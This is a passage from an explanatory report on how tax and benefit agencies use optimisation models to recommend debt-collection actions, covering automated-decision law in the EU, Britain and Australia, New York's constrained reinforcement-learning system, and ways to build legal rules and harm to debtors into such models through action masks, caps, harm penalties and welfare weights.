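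The ATO as a whole issued over 40% fewer garnishee notices that year than it had planned. Major computer failures had created backlogs, and the ATO had moved staff to priority work, which increased the risk of mistakes. Tough actions became a problem at one office while the national total was unusually low. Anyone monitoring only the total would have missed the problem, and a national cap on notices would not have prevented it.

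The Inspector-General recommended better models for selecting garnishee cases, with more feedback from the staff who handle them. These models only choose candidates for garnishee notices. The review also mentions an ATO approach called "Next Best Action", but the internal document it cites for this dates from January 2018, after the events in Adelaide. There is no evidence that an effectiveness-ranking model produced the notices there.

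### When a recommendation counts as a decision

An agency might argue that its model only makes recommendations and its staff make the decisions. The strength of this argument depends on the country.

Since 25 May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to face fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a levy or a benefit cut. National law can authorise exceptions if it includes suitable safeguards.

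In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended this right to some recommendations. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores and leaves lending decisions to banks. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a levy recommendation that staff routinely follow would probably count as an automated decision in the EU.

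Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to the country's public employment service, which had planned to use software to sort jobseekers into three groups by their chance of finding work. Advisers would have been able to change the result, but the court held that this could still be an automated decision if the software's result largely determined the adviser's choice. The court sent the case back to a lower court.

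The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. These include having the system overseen by people who understand the risk of relying on it too much. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027. Tax collection isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the Act more clearly covers a model that recommends benefit sanctions than one that recommends levies for unpaid tax.

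Britain loosened its version of the GDPR rule on 5 February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Organisations can now leave most significant decisions to software if they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for human intervention. The law treats a decision as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". An official who approves each levy within seconds would probably not meet that standard, but one who reads the file and is free to refuse would.

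Britain sets stricter limits on automated decisions that use health data. The organisation needs the person's explicit consent or, broadly, legal authority and a substantial public interest. An agency that added medical information so that its software could spare ill debtors might therefore have to meet a higher legal standard than one that ignored illness.

The Social Security Act 1998 also lets computers make benefit decisions in Britain, so a sanction is not unlawful just because no human official made it. Data protection law in Britain and the EU covers only people, so a small building company could not use it to challenge a levy, even one that put it out of business, although a sole trader could.

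Australia has no equivalent general right. Its social security law lets computer programs make decisions and treats these as decisions by the head of DEWR. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that the courts have not settled whether an official must personally make every discretionary decision, and recommends that agencies get independent legal advice before automating one.

For tax debts, the leading case is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The ATO sent a taxpayer a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him settle his debt without paying further interest. The majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision to waive the interest, because nobody had considered the question and reached a conclusion. On that view, a model's recommendation is not a decision until an official adopts it.

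From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require the organisations it covers to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in programs that make significant decisions or contribute substantially and directly to them. This could include a model that recommends levies, even if an official makes each decision. The new duty does not give clients a right to a human review.

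An older law may be more useful to an Australian client. Since 1980, the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 has let people challenge an official who applies a policy "without regard to the merits of the particular case". An official who approved every levy that a model recommended could break this rule, even if each levy passed every yes/no test.

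## Removing forbidden actions before the model chooses: the New York tax system

Where software can check a service rule, an agency doesn't have to hope that its model will learn to obey it. It can take the forbidden action off the list before the model chooses. The usual tool is an action mask, which gives each action a 1 if the client may receive it and a 0 if not. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, define the candidate actions in this way:

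candidate actions for client C = every action a for which mask(C, a) = 1

The model ranks only these candidates, so a levy with a 0 cannot win, however much money the model expects it to recover.

A cap limits how many times the agency may use an action in a given period, such as 2,000 phone calls a day. New York State's Department of Taxation and Finance combined masks and caps in a system it developed with IBM and switched on in December 2009. At the time, the department was collecting over $1 billion a year in overdue taxes.

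### From a taxpayer's file to a recommendation

State law requires New York's tax department to file a warrant before it can levy a bank account, garnish wages or seize other assets. A warrant is a legal claim against the debtor's property and can damage the debtor's credit.

To recommend an action, the system Miller and colleagues describe first reduces a taxpayer's file to about 200 facts, such as how much tax the person paid last year, how often they have filed for bankruptcy and how many sources of money the state could take from.

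A separate program compares these facts with about 300 business and legal rules that the department's staff wrote, and produces a yes/no value for each action. One rule forbids a levy unless the taxpayer has at least one completed warrant. Others forbid letters to an invalid address, or to anyone with an active promise to pay within 30 days.

The model then sorts taxpayers into segments whose members it predicts will respond similarly to each action. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) reports that the model was trained on about a million records, covering a couple of hundred thousand taxpayers at five to ten points in time each.

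Finally, an optimiser decides how many taxpayers in each segment should get each action. It first splits the segments into smaller groups, so that everybody in a group has the same mask. Leaving out some details, it solves this problem:

maximise the sum of R(x, a) × M(x, a) over all groups x and actions a

M(x, a) is the number of taxpayers in group x who get action a, and R(x, a) is the predicted long-term reward from each of them, mainly in dollars. The optimiser has to respect four conditions:

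- M(x, a) is 0 wherever the mask forbids action a.
- The actions in each office take no more staff hours than the office has.
- The total for each action stays within its cap.
- The actions in each group add up to the number of taxpayers in it, with "take no action" counting as an action.

Without these conditions, the optimiser would simply give everybody in a group the action with the largest R.

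The solution specifies how many people in a group should get each action, but not which people. If it allots a warrant to half of a group, the published method gives each member a 50% chance of getting one. Every week, the system carried out more than 30,000 automated collection actions and sent staff more than 8,000 pieces of work that needed a person.

### Why the system looks ahead

A ranking by immediate payment would undervalue warrants, because part of their worth lies in the levies they make possible. The department's system therefore treats collection as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes each case as moving between states, such as "no warrant" and "warrant filed". Each action brings in some reward and affects which state comes next. The constrained version adds limits on what the decision policy may do. The value of an action is then:

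value now = expected payment now + γ × expected value of the policy's permitted choice in the next state

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later money counts for a little less. Suppose γ is 0.95, a letter would recover 15% of a debt, and a warrant would recover nothing by itself but allow a levy that recovers 55%. The warrant is then worth 0.95 × 0.55, or about 0.52, compared with 0.15 for the letter. If the agency had only enough staff to levy half of the debtors with warrants, and the others paid nothing, the warrant's value would fall to about 0.26. The system repeats this calculation several times with the limits in force, so a shortage of staff for levies also lowers the value of warrants.

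A simpler design would ignore the limits during training and apply them only when allocating actions. Abe and colleagues compared the two designs on records of charity appeals and department-store marketing, and found that building the limits into training worked better. In the charity data, the advantage was about 4% of the rewards from the original mailings.

More recent work also supports planning ahead. In *DECODE*, Prado, de Souza and colleagues (2026) simulated a lender that could contact borrowers by text, WhatsApp or phone and offer them discounts. Two models were scored as a percentage of the best possible result, and their scores rose by 15 to 17 percentage points when they planned six months ahead instead of one. The researchers deliberately simulated a world where planning mattered a lot, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere.

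Looking ahead can lead a model to recommend gentler or tougher actions. In the microloan study, planning over the whole loan reduced harsh actions more than planning each instalment separately. But in New York, looking ahead also credits a warrant for the levy that follows. Cao and Zhu's division by t² has the opposite effect.

### Staff limits that favour warrants

Limits on staff time restrain tough actions at the Australian Taxation Office, but they may not have done so in New York, where the call centre had 225 staff hours a day.

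| Action | Staff hours per action | Daily cap | Most that 225 hours would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.01 | 5,000 | 22,500 |
| Warrant | 0.01 | 5,000 | 22,500 |
| Wage garnishment | 0.01 | 10 | 22,500 |
| Levy | 0.09 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Phone call | 0.14 | 2,000 | 1,607 |

A warrant took 36 seconds of staff time and a phone call more than eight minutes. If a call brings in $100 on average and a warrant $50, an hour of calls brings in about $714 and an hour of warrants $5,000. When staff time is limited, an optimiser will choose warrants, although each call recovers twice as much and gives the debtor a chance to explain. A letter takes as little time as a warrant, so the limit on staff time doesn't favour either.

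Most of the caps are too high to make much difference. The call centre would run out of hours at 2,500 levies, half the number the cap allows. The cap on wage garnishments, ten a day, is the only published one that would clearly have kept a tough action rare. Neither paper explains why the department set it so low.

### More money from fewer warrants

Revenue from overdue taxes rose by $83 million, or 8%, between 2009 and 2010. Miller and colleagues report that the department issued 9% fewer warrants and 3% fewer levies, while revenue per warrant rose by 22% and revenue per levy by 11%. Taft (2011), in *IBM Analytics Helps New York State Recover $83 Million in Taxes*, quotes the state's tax commissioner, Thomas Mattox, as saying that in many cases "a less intrusive path will be as effective". These results led the department to reconsider its long-held assumption that more warrants and levies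 would always bring in more money.

This is encouraging, but it is a before-and-after comparison written by the agency and its supplier, IBM. They submitted the work for an industry award, and IBM was selling the software to other agencies by April 2011. Revenue had already been growing by 2–4% a year, so Miller and colleagues credit the system with only $40–50 million of the increase.

The comparison could overstate or understate what the system achieved, because other things also changed. According to INFORMS (2011), the society that runs the award, the governor had asked the department to collect more to reduce the state's deficit. The economy was also starting to recover. But the department was short of staff for much of 2010, and 2009 was a hard year to beat because a new scheme had just matched debtors with their bank accounts.

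The rise in revenue per warrant also doesn't necessarily mean that the department collected more. If the 9% of warrants it stopped issuing would have recovered nothing, dropping them would have raised the average by about 10% with no change in total revenue. It would still have helped the thousands of people who avoided a pointless warrant.

The published results compare one year with the next. The department could have run a better test by using its old rules on some taxpayers and the new recommendations on similar ones, because the system could run two models side by side until one was clearly better. The results also measure money collected and actions taken, but not whether debtors could still pay their rent.

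It is hard to tell whether the department still uses the optimiser. Williams (2024), in *NY AI Regulation Bill May Impede Tax Dept. Operations*, quotes Argi O'Leary, a former head of civil enforcement who left in 2021. She said the department used automated business rules to collect tax debts and that she wasn't aware of any AI there. Both statements could be true even if the optimiser was running, because it delivers its recommendations as rules.

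State law now requires a yearly public list of automated decision-making tools (New York State Senate, *Automated decision-making tool inventory*, 2026). The state's first AI inventory is little help, however. *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (New York Focus, 2026) reports that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies disclosed any AI that could directly affect the public, and that several well-known programs were missing.

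### Whether the old sequence was fair

Miller and colleagues argue that putting every case through the old sequence of call, warrant and levy was unfair as well as inefficient. They say the new system replaced decisions based on "what we could do" with decisions based on "what we should do". A phone call, for example, is unlikely to work on somebody who has repeatedly paid only under enforcement, while somebody who falls behind once after years of paying on time deserves extra effort before a warrant.

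They have a point that treating everybody the same is a poor definition of fairness. But the old sequence gave everyone a phone call in which they could mention an illness or a lost job. A model that sends people with poor payment records straight to a warrant takes that chance away, even though a poor record can reflect hardship as easily as unwillingness to pay. A mask could preserve the call by forbidding a warrant until somebody has tried to phone.

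Tailoring also doesn't stop a model from treating nearly everybody in a large group the same way. In one published segment, the optimiser allocated a warrant to 5,103 of 5,255 cases, or 97%, and no action to the other 152. The daily cap was 5,000, so the allocation presumably covered more than one day. The taxpayers in this segment had paid little tax the year before and had at least one source of money. Their sales tax accounts were inactive, so many may have been businesses that had closed.

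The other two published segments got milder treatment. In one, whose members had paid more tax the previous year, 82% of cases got a letter. In the other, the optimiser moved 12% to a district office and left the rest alone. So the system did not recommend warrants for everyone, but three examples picked by its designers are too few to show how often it came close to doing so.

### A mask for four debtors

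We can apply a mask to the four debtors for whom a levy always ranked first. Suppose the agency has not filed a warrant against B, and its rules protect D's benefit income.

| Client | May the agency levy? | Recommendation | Predicted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Levy | 0.80 |
| B | No, because there is no warrant | Payment plan | 0.55 |
| C | Yes | Levy | 0.50 |
| D | No, because the income is protected | Payment plan | 0.20 |
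| Average | | | 0.5125 |

Obeying its rules lowers the agency's average recovery from 0.60 to 0.5125. The true loss may be smaller, because the prediction of 0.40 for a levy on D may be too high. If the true figure were 0.10, levying everybody would recover only 0.525 on average, and the mask would reduce that by 0.0125.

B's protection may not last. If the agency can file a warrant now and levy B at the next step, a model that looks ahead values the warrant at 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67, and the plan at 0.55, so it recommends the warrant. A mask that enforces the order of escalation delays the levy, which helps if B uses the time to pay or explain, but the model still recommends steps that lead to a levy.

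The mask permits a levy on C that may be disproportionate. If C owes $800, the levy is expected to recover $120 more than the plan. Whether the extra $120 justifies emptying C's bank account depends on what the money in it was for. The agency could forbid levies on debts under $1,000, which would protect C but would also protect a wealthy debtor who owes $900.

A cap of one levy would also spare C, because A offers the larger gain. Average recovery would then be 0.475. But the cap protects whoever is least profitable to levy, and it is a coincidence if that is also the person a levy would hurt most.

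### Missing, outdated and badly combined rules

Most masks will permit a levy on a client who is ill if no rule covers illness or the database has no entry for it. An agency can reverse this default for tough actions, so that a levy gets a 0 until the records show that somebody has spoken to the client and checked for hardship. New York's warrant rule works this way, since it forbids a levy unless the records contain a warrant. The drawback is that some debtors who could pay will avoid a levy because their records are incomplete.

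Rules also go out of date. In the unlawful Australian cancellations, a mask copied from the old law would have failed just as the software did. But Stappert and colleagues point out that an organisation can put a new mask on a trained model without retraining it. This stops the forbidden action at once, but may not be enough in a system that looks ahead. If New York banned levies on small debts, a model trained under the old rules would still score warrants on small debtors as if they could lead to levies.

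When applying a rule takes judgement, the safest use of a mask is to block the tough action with a 0 until an official has looked at the case.

With 300 rules, the way the agency combines them also matters. Stappert and colleagues describe two methods. One permits an action only if every mask permits it. The other ranks the masks and uses the lower-ranked one only if the higher-ranked one forbids nothing. The second method could seriously harm D. Suppose the higher-ranked mask covers practical matters and forbids a letter because D's address is invalid. The lower-ranked mask, which protects D's income, then has no effect, and the model may recommend a levy. Agencies should use the first method for protective rules. This method can rule out every action for some clients, so "take no action" needs to stay on the list, as it does in New York.

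Masks can also be too strict. Stappert and colleagues simulated a shop that reorders stock with unpredictable delivery times, using masks based on a rule of thumb for how much to order. The masks cut costs by 2–5% when running out of stock was expensive, but raised them by 9–16% when it was cheap, because the rule of thumb was then a poor guide. An agency should therefore keep its staff's beliefs about what works separate from its protective rules. Lost revenue is a good reason to drop a mask based on those beliefs, but not to drop a rule that protects sick people, since that rule is expected to cost money.

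### Masks, penalties and learned rules

Some designers leave forbidden actions on the list and penalise the model for choosing them. *VAM* (2026), a study of language models playing chess, explains that a finite penalty discourages a forbidden action, and only an infinite one is equivalent to removing it. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) tested masks, which remove forbidden actions before the model chooses. Masks kept working as the number of forbidden actions grew, while models trained with penalties sometimes struggled to earn any reward. The masked models still behaved usefully after the masks were removed, but that is not enough for a legal rule, so an agency should keep its mask in place.

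Training without a mask can also distort the choice among permitted actions, a problem that *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) analyses. In debt collection, a model penalised for recommending levies on protected clients might learn to avoid levies on people who can easily pay.

A model could also try to learn the mask. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) criticises methods that learn what is permitted the same way they learn rewards, because permission is fixed while rewards vary by chance. An agency may need hundreds of cases to estimate how much a levy recovers, but one clear answer from a lawyer can settle whether it may levy a certain kind of income. The agency shouldn't test this by levying people and waiting for complaints.

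### Limits for the average client and for each client

New York's staff limits and caps apply to the department's workload at a given time. They don't limit how much one taxpayer goes through over several years, though one of the 300 rules might. The standard constrained Markov decision process limits totals that build up over time, but usually only on average. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) compares this with stricter limits.

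Suppose an agency wants to take no more than one week's income from a client in a year. Out of 100 clients, it takes ten weeks' income from ten and nothing from the other 90. The average is one week, which meets a limit on the average. But the agency has broken a limit that applies to every client, and also one that lets at most 5% of clients lose more than a week's income, because 10% did.

To enforce the stricter limits, Jiang and colleagues add a running total of past costs to the facts about each case and penalise the model whenever the total exceeds the limit. With an infinite penalty, the best policy never exceeds the limit. This works only if the agency keeps the running total, because a levy that is acceptable for one client may be too much for another who had one last month.

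In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) developed a method that lets an organisation change the limit after training, which would be convenient when a minister or a court changes the rules. They tested it on simulated dialogue and driving. The limit again applies to average harm, and the method sometimes meets it by choosing between actions at random. If a payment plan has a harm score of 0.1, a levy has 0.5 and the limit is 0.2, the method would levy about one in four similar clients. Average harm would then meet the limit, but the harm score for each levied client would be well above it.

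*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) reviews many other methods, including some meant to keep a model within its limits while it is still learning. All of them need a numerical measure of whatever they limit. An agency can use its own records to add up the money it has taken from a client, but those records won't include a missed rent payment or a worsening illness.

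## Putting the harm into what the model maximises

An agency can also leave a levy on the list of candidate actions but lower its score when it would hurt the client. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) proposes subtracting a weighted harm term from whatever a decision-maker is trying to maximise. For a debt agency, the score becomes:

score(C, a) = r(C, a) − λ × h(C, a)

Here h(C, a) is the predicted harm to client C from action a, and λ is how much recovery the agency will give up to avoid one unit of harm. In the paper, the quantity to maximise already includes what happens to the person, so λ gives harm extra weight. If the reward counts only money, harm has no weight until the agency sets λ.

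### Four debtors at three prices

Suppose the agency rates harm from 0 to 1, with letters and payment plans at 0. A levy does the most harm to client D, who is ill and lives on benefits. The model recommends a payment plan instead of a levy when the weight on harm is greater than the levy's gain over the plan divided by the levy's harm.

| Client | Levy's gain over the plan | Harm from a levy | Price above which the plan wins |
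|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.10 | 3.50 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

The next table compares three prices on harm with the earlier mask. The mask forbade levies on B, who had no warrant, and on D, whose income the rules protect.

| Safeguard | Who gets a levy | Average recovery | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 0 | A, B, C and D | 0.60 | 1.40 |
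| Price of 0.5 | A and B | 0.5125 | 0.30 |
| Price of 1 | A | 0.475 | 0.10 |
| Mask alone | A and C | 0.5125 | 0.50 |
| Mask and a price of 0.5 | A | 0.475 | 0.10 |

A harm penalty of 0.5 recovers as much as the mask and does less harm. A levy gains 0.15 from either B or C but hurts C twice as much, so the penalty spares C instead of B, the one the mask spares.

But the levy on B would be illegal without a warrant. No single weight on harm could give the same result as the mask, because any weight low enough to allow a levy on C also allows one on B. The warrant rule protects B for reasons unrelated to how much harm a levy would do. A weight on harm therefore cannot replace a legal rule, and an agency that wants to reduce harm within the law needs both.

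The harm penalty also works only if the model can predict whom a levy would hurt most. If it has few records of levies on ill people, it may predict the average harm of 0.35 for everybody. A penalty weight of 0.5 then takes 0.175 off every levy's score. The model still recommends a levy for A and D, whose gains are 0.35 and 0.20, but not for B and C. The agency would spare two people who could cope better and levy the one who is ill. Even so, this method addresses harm more directly than Cao and Zhu's remedy of dividing the reward by time squared, which contains no estimate of harm.

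### Counting harm more heavily than an equal benefit

In medicine, benefit and harm are often the same kind of outcome, such as whether a patient lives. A doctor who follows the principle "do no harm" may consider it worse to kill a patient who would have survived than to fail to save one who would have died. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, turn this into a rule for each group of similar patients. Treat the group if:

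(benefit weight × share helped) − (harm weight × share harmed) > cost of treatment

Suppose a free treatment would help 30% of a group and harm 20%. If benefit and harm count equally, the result is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, so the rule is to treat the group. If harm counts twice as much, the result is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, so the rule is not to treat it.

The researchers applied this to records of 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had a diagnostic catheter put into the artery leading to the lungs. They estimated that the procedure raised deaths within 30 days by 4.5 percentage points overall, although it seemed to help some kinds of patient. With equal weights, the rule they learned could in the worst case harm 6% of patients and miss more than 18% whom the procedure would help. As they raised the weight on harm, the rule recommended the procedure for fewer patients.

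The results also depended on what each rule was compared with. When harm was given more weight, comparing the rule with never using the catheter led to a more cautious rule than comparing it with the best possible use of the catheter. A debt agency would likewise have to choose whether to judge its model against issuing no levies or against some ideal use of them.

### Why nobody can count the people an action harms

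These figures are worst cases because no data can show the actual share of clients harmed. To know whether a levy left a client worse off than a payment plan would have, an agency would have to see the same client's outcome under both, but each client gets only one. A randomised experiment doesn't solve this because it compares different groups of clients.

*Agnostic Characterization of Interference in Randomized Experiments* (2024) illustrates the problem with 100 people, of whom 80 would do well with a treatment and 40 would do well without it. The treatment could help 40 people and harm nobody, or it could help 60 and harm 20. An experiment would give the same results in both cases, apart from chance variation.

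The data do set limits on the answer. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest ones possible. Let p be the share of clients who keep up with their rent under a payment plan, and q the share who do so after a levy:

- The smallest possible share harmed is p − q, or 0 if q is larger than p.
- The largest possible share harmed is the smaller of p and 1 − q.

If 80% keep up under a plan and 60% after a levy, the levy harms between 20% and 40% of them in this way. Knowing more about the clients can narrow the range. Suppose half of them have savings, and all of them keep up under a plan and 90% do after a levy. For the other half, the figures are 60% and 30%. The levy then harms exactly 10% of the first half and between 30% and 60% of the second. Across all clients, the range is therefore 20% to 35%.

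Kallus used this method on a trial of job counselling in France, where a switch from private to public counsellors would slightly increase the average chance of finding work within six months. The results were consistent with the switch harming nobody until Kallus included details about the jobseekers. The lower limit on the share of people harmed was then above zero, so some people who would have found work with a private counsellor would not find it with a public one. A government might want to know this before switching, even though the method can't identify those people.

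### A limit on the share of people left worse off

An agency can also set a maximum share of people that its model may harm, instead of weighting harm. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) treats each decision as a test of the hypothesis that treatment would harm the person. The method compares the person with past participants for whom treatment may be harmful, such as treated people who did badly and untreated people who did well. The model recommends treatment only if the comparison gives strong enough evidence against harm.

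They tried this on an experiment in which a chatbot talked to each participant about a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. A result counted as good if the participant's belief score was below 50 out of 100 afterwards. They set the limit on harm at 2.5% of people and tested two versions of the method on 667 participants.

| Rule | People treated | Estimated share harmed | Share with a good result |
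|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Limit harm, aiming for the best average result | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Limit harm, aiming to treat the most people | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

Leaving out fewer than a tenth of participants brought the estimated harm within the limit, with little loss in the average result. The harm estimates have standard errors of about one percentage point, so the true difference between the rules is uncertain, but Jin and Egami designed the estimates to err on the high side.

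The method's strongest guarantee requires a randomised experiment. In simulations without one, the method could exceed its limit when the model of outcomes and the model of how treatments had been chosen were both wrong. A debt agency would probably have to work without such an experiment, since it cannot randomly levy the clients it protects.

An overall limit can also hide harm to a small group. If an agency has 100,000 clients and 2,000 are seriously ill, a limit of 2.5% permits harm to 2,500 people, who could include every ill client. Jin and Egami explain how to apply the limit within each group. That would help only those ill clients whose illness the agency has recorded.

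Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, extend this kind of limit to several actions and to an agency that already has a way of choosing between them. They maximise the average outcome while keeping the worst-case harm from any change below a fixed amount. Groups take priority according to this score:

priority = average gain from the change / largest possible harm from it

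In one example, a new treatment would raise the success rate from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group gains more, but up to 15% of its members could fail with the new treatment when they would have succeeded without it. In the second group, at most 5% could be harmed this way, because only 5% fail with the new treatment. Dividing each group's gain by its maximum possible harm gives scores of 3.3 and 8, so the second group gets priority.

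Their solution often moves a group straight to the action with the best average result, skipping the actions in between. If levies had the best average result for debtors who now get letters, it would move those debtors to levies without first offering them payment plans. An agency would need a mask to preserve its order of escalation.

The researchers also ranked possible changes of treatment in a breast cancer trial with 987 patients. The ranking depended on their assumptions about what they couldn't observe, and simulations suggested that a trial of this size would identify only about half of the six highest-priority changes. Many agencies have far more records than this trial did, but not necessarily for the small groups that matter most here.

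Scauda and colleagues acknowledge that they treat benefit and harm as changes in a single outcome. In debt collection, the agency gets most of the benefit and the client suffers the harm. If the outcome were whether the client pays, a "harmed" client would be one who would have paid under a plan but doesn't pay after a levy. Limiting the number of such clients would protect the agency's revenue, so the outcome has to be something like keeping up with the rent if the limit is to protect clients.

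### More weight for the people who are worst off

The methods above compare each person's situation with what it would otherwise have been, so losing $50 can count equally for a rich client and a poor one. Economists have developed objectives that give more weight to people who end up with less. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (Fan, Qi and Xu, 2025) maximises the average outcome of the worst-off fraction α of the population. This is the ordinary average when α is 1, and it approaches the philosopher John Rawls's principle of doing the best for the least advantaged as α approaches 0.

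Suppose four clients have $100, $300, $600 and $1,000 left each month after rent. A new policy would cost the first two $50 each and give the other two $200 each. The average would rise from $500 to $575, but the average of the poorer half would fall from $200 to $150. An agency with α at 1 would adopt the policy, while one with α at 0.5 would reject it.

Fan and colleagues tested their method on data from a large American job-training experiment. Policies that aimed to help the bottom 25% or 30% also did fairly well on a range of other measures, but those that aimed to help the bottom 80%, or to raise the average, could leave the bottom 25% substantially worse off.

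A less abrupt approach counts everybody but gives more weight to people at lower ranks. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) calls this "equality-minded". Weights can also depend on the risk that people faced before the agency acted. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024), one number controls how steeply the weights rise with this risk. When it is 2, somebody at the 75th percentile of risk counts about 2.7 times as much as somebody at the 25th.

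A debt agency could easily apply these methods to the wrong outcome. If the outcome is the share of debt recovered, the "worst-off" client is D, from whom the agency recovers least. Giving D more weight would then strengthen the case for a levy on D. Similarly, debt agencies often classify clients as high-risk because they are unlikely to pay, rather than because they are likely to suffer.

The outcome also cannot be the client's money alone, because a model would then hardly ever recommend a levy. The agency would have to add the value of the revenue to the outcome or set a minimum amount to collect.

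### Changing current practice only where the data support it

Caution can also mean staying close to what an agency already does. In their paper on extrapolating from fixed rules, Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the new rule that does best in the worst case across all models that fit the existing data. If they can't show that a change is safe, they keep the current rule. This limits the chance that the new rule does worse than the old one.

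In the earlier example, the agency levies only people with both a job and savings. The method would keep people with neither on payment plans, because the agency has no data on levying them and a levy might recover less from them. If only money counts, the method would also continue the existing levies, which recover 0.70 compared with 0.55 under a plan. Protecting the people already being levied requires counting harm too. If a levy does them 0.40 of harm and harm has a weight of 0.5, the levy's score falls to 0.50 and the method switches them to plans.

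The researchers applied the method to a tool that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on releasing people before trial. They had data on 1,891 cases. One part of the tool flags people who might commit a violent crime if released. When the researchers gave such a crime a low enough weight, they could safely classify some people as lower risk. When they gave it a high weight, the method kept the existing scores. It also kept the existing recommendations on cash bail, because the data were too noisy to justify a change.

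So the method's recommendations depended on a price here too. Keeping current practice when in doubt is reassuring if that practice is reasonable. But if an agency routinely levies people in hospital, the levies can continue under this method until there is good evidence for stopping them.

### Should harm have a price at all?

The best argument for putting a price on harm is that it makes a hidden choice visible. A model that counts only money already prices harm at zero. Once an agency writes down another number, people can see its effects. In the table of four debtors, raising the price from 0.5 to 1 lowers average recovery by 0.0375 and spares B a levy. A minister can defend or criticise that trade. With a price, the same amount of harm also counts equally, whoever suffers it.

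The main objection is that a large enough debt can then justify any harm. Suppose the agency measures recovery in dollars and prices one unit of harm at $10,000. Levying D does 0.70 units of harm, priced at $7,000. A levy recovers an extra 20% of D's debt compared with a plan, so it scores higher once the debt exceeds $35,000. D is just as ill owing $36,000 as owing $34,000, and none of the extra money goes to D as compensation.

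Measuring recovery as a share of the debt removes this problem, but recovering an extra 20% of a $500 debt would then justify as much harm as recovering an extra 20% of a $50,000 debt.

One reply is that people's rights should be fixed limits, and prices should only influence the choice among the actions these limits allow. On this view, the agency should never consider a levy that leaves D without money for food, however large the debt. It could still use a price to decide between a levy and a plan for A, because neither would violate A's rights.

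This requires a limit on the harm to each person. In *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (2026), Scauda and colleagues admit that their own method's limit on total harm is not enough, and contrast it with a stricter requirement not to treat any type of person whom the treatment would harm on average. Suppose the agency allows a total harm of 0.80 for every four clients like A, B, C and D. The policy that recovers most would levy A, B and C, for a harm of 0.70, and use the remaining 0.10 to levy one in seven of the clients like D. If the agency instead forbids any levy that does more than 0.30 of harm, it spares everyone like C and D.

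Mathematically, a high enough price can do much the same job as a limit. Jiang and colleagues calculate a penalty for exceeding the limit that is certain to be large enough. To keep the chance of exceeding the limit at or below a chosen level, the penalty per unit of harm must be at least:

(best reward with no limit − best reward if no case exceeds the limit) / (permitted chance × limit)

For the four debtors, with a limit of 0.30 and a permitted chance of 5%, this is (0.60 − 0.5125) / (0.05 × 0.30), or about 5.8. Any value above 0.375 would stop the levies on C and D, but the formula has to work without information about the individual cases. They warn that the older method of penalising average harm does not guarantee that the model will stay within the limit.

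Critics of fixed limits can point out that setting a limit also involves trade-offs. When HMRC takes money from a bank account, it must leave the debtor £5,000, but somebody chose that figure over £3,000 or £10,000 and presumably considered the lost revenue. Strict priority for the worst-off has a similar difficulty. Scauda and colleagues cite the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi, who objected that it puts a tiny gain for the worst-off above very large losses for others.

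These are good reasons to choose limits carefully, but limits and prices still differ. A limit settles the trade-off once and in public, and it protects a debtor however much she owes. With a price, the agency weighs her welfare against her debt every time the model runs. Limits seem the better choice for harms as serious as losing a home or going without food. A price suits smaller harms, for which an absolute ban would be excessive.

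### Who sets the price, and from what evidence

If the team that runs the model also sets the weight on harm, it will have a reason to set it too low. Suppose managers want average recovery to reach 0.55. The team can achieve this by lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.3, which adds a levy on C. Someone who checks only the service rules would not notice, because none of them has changed. Ministers or a body independent of the collection team could set the weight instead, and publishing it would make it harder to lower unnoticed.

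Some of the evidence can come from studies of what happens to clients, such as those that measure earnings losses after benefit sanctions. These losses put a money value on some harms, but an agency that counts only lost earnings will assign almost no cost to levying a retired or seriously ill person.

An agency could also ask the public how much weight to give the harm. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) argues for research into people's preferences, because the best policy depends on how strongly they care about equality and whether they want it between all individuals or only between groups. Surveys would give the chosen weight more legitimacy, although people who have never been in debt may underestimate the harm a levy does.

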